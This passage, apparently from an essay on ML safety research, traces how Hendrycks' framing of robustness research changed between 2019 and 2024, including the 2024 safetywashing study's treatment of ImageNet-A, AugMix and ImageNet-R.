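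The emphasis shifted in 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to show that a method improves the balance between safety and capability, for instance by reporting its effects on both ImageNet accuracy and a safety metric. They gave pretraining and self-supervised learning as examples of capability work that happens to help safety goals, although Hendrycks had earlier published papers recommending both as ways to improve robustness. They still included unusual situations in their definition of robustness research, but their table of research priorities lists only resistance to adversaries under robustness.

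In 2024, Hendrycks co-authored the study that classed ImageNet-A, his own benchmark, among those prone to safetywashing. The same study cites some of his other robustness work, AugMix and the ImageNet-R paper, as examples of real safety progress. In 2019 he had justified robustness research by what deployed systems need. By 2024 he also wanted it to produce improvements that a more capable model would not have brought anyway. On the published evidence, DeepAugment with AugMix meets that standard for ImageNet-C, while a larger network's results on ImageNet-A do not.
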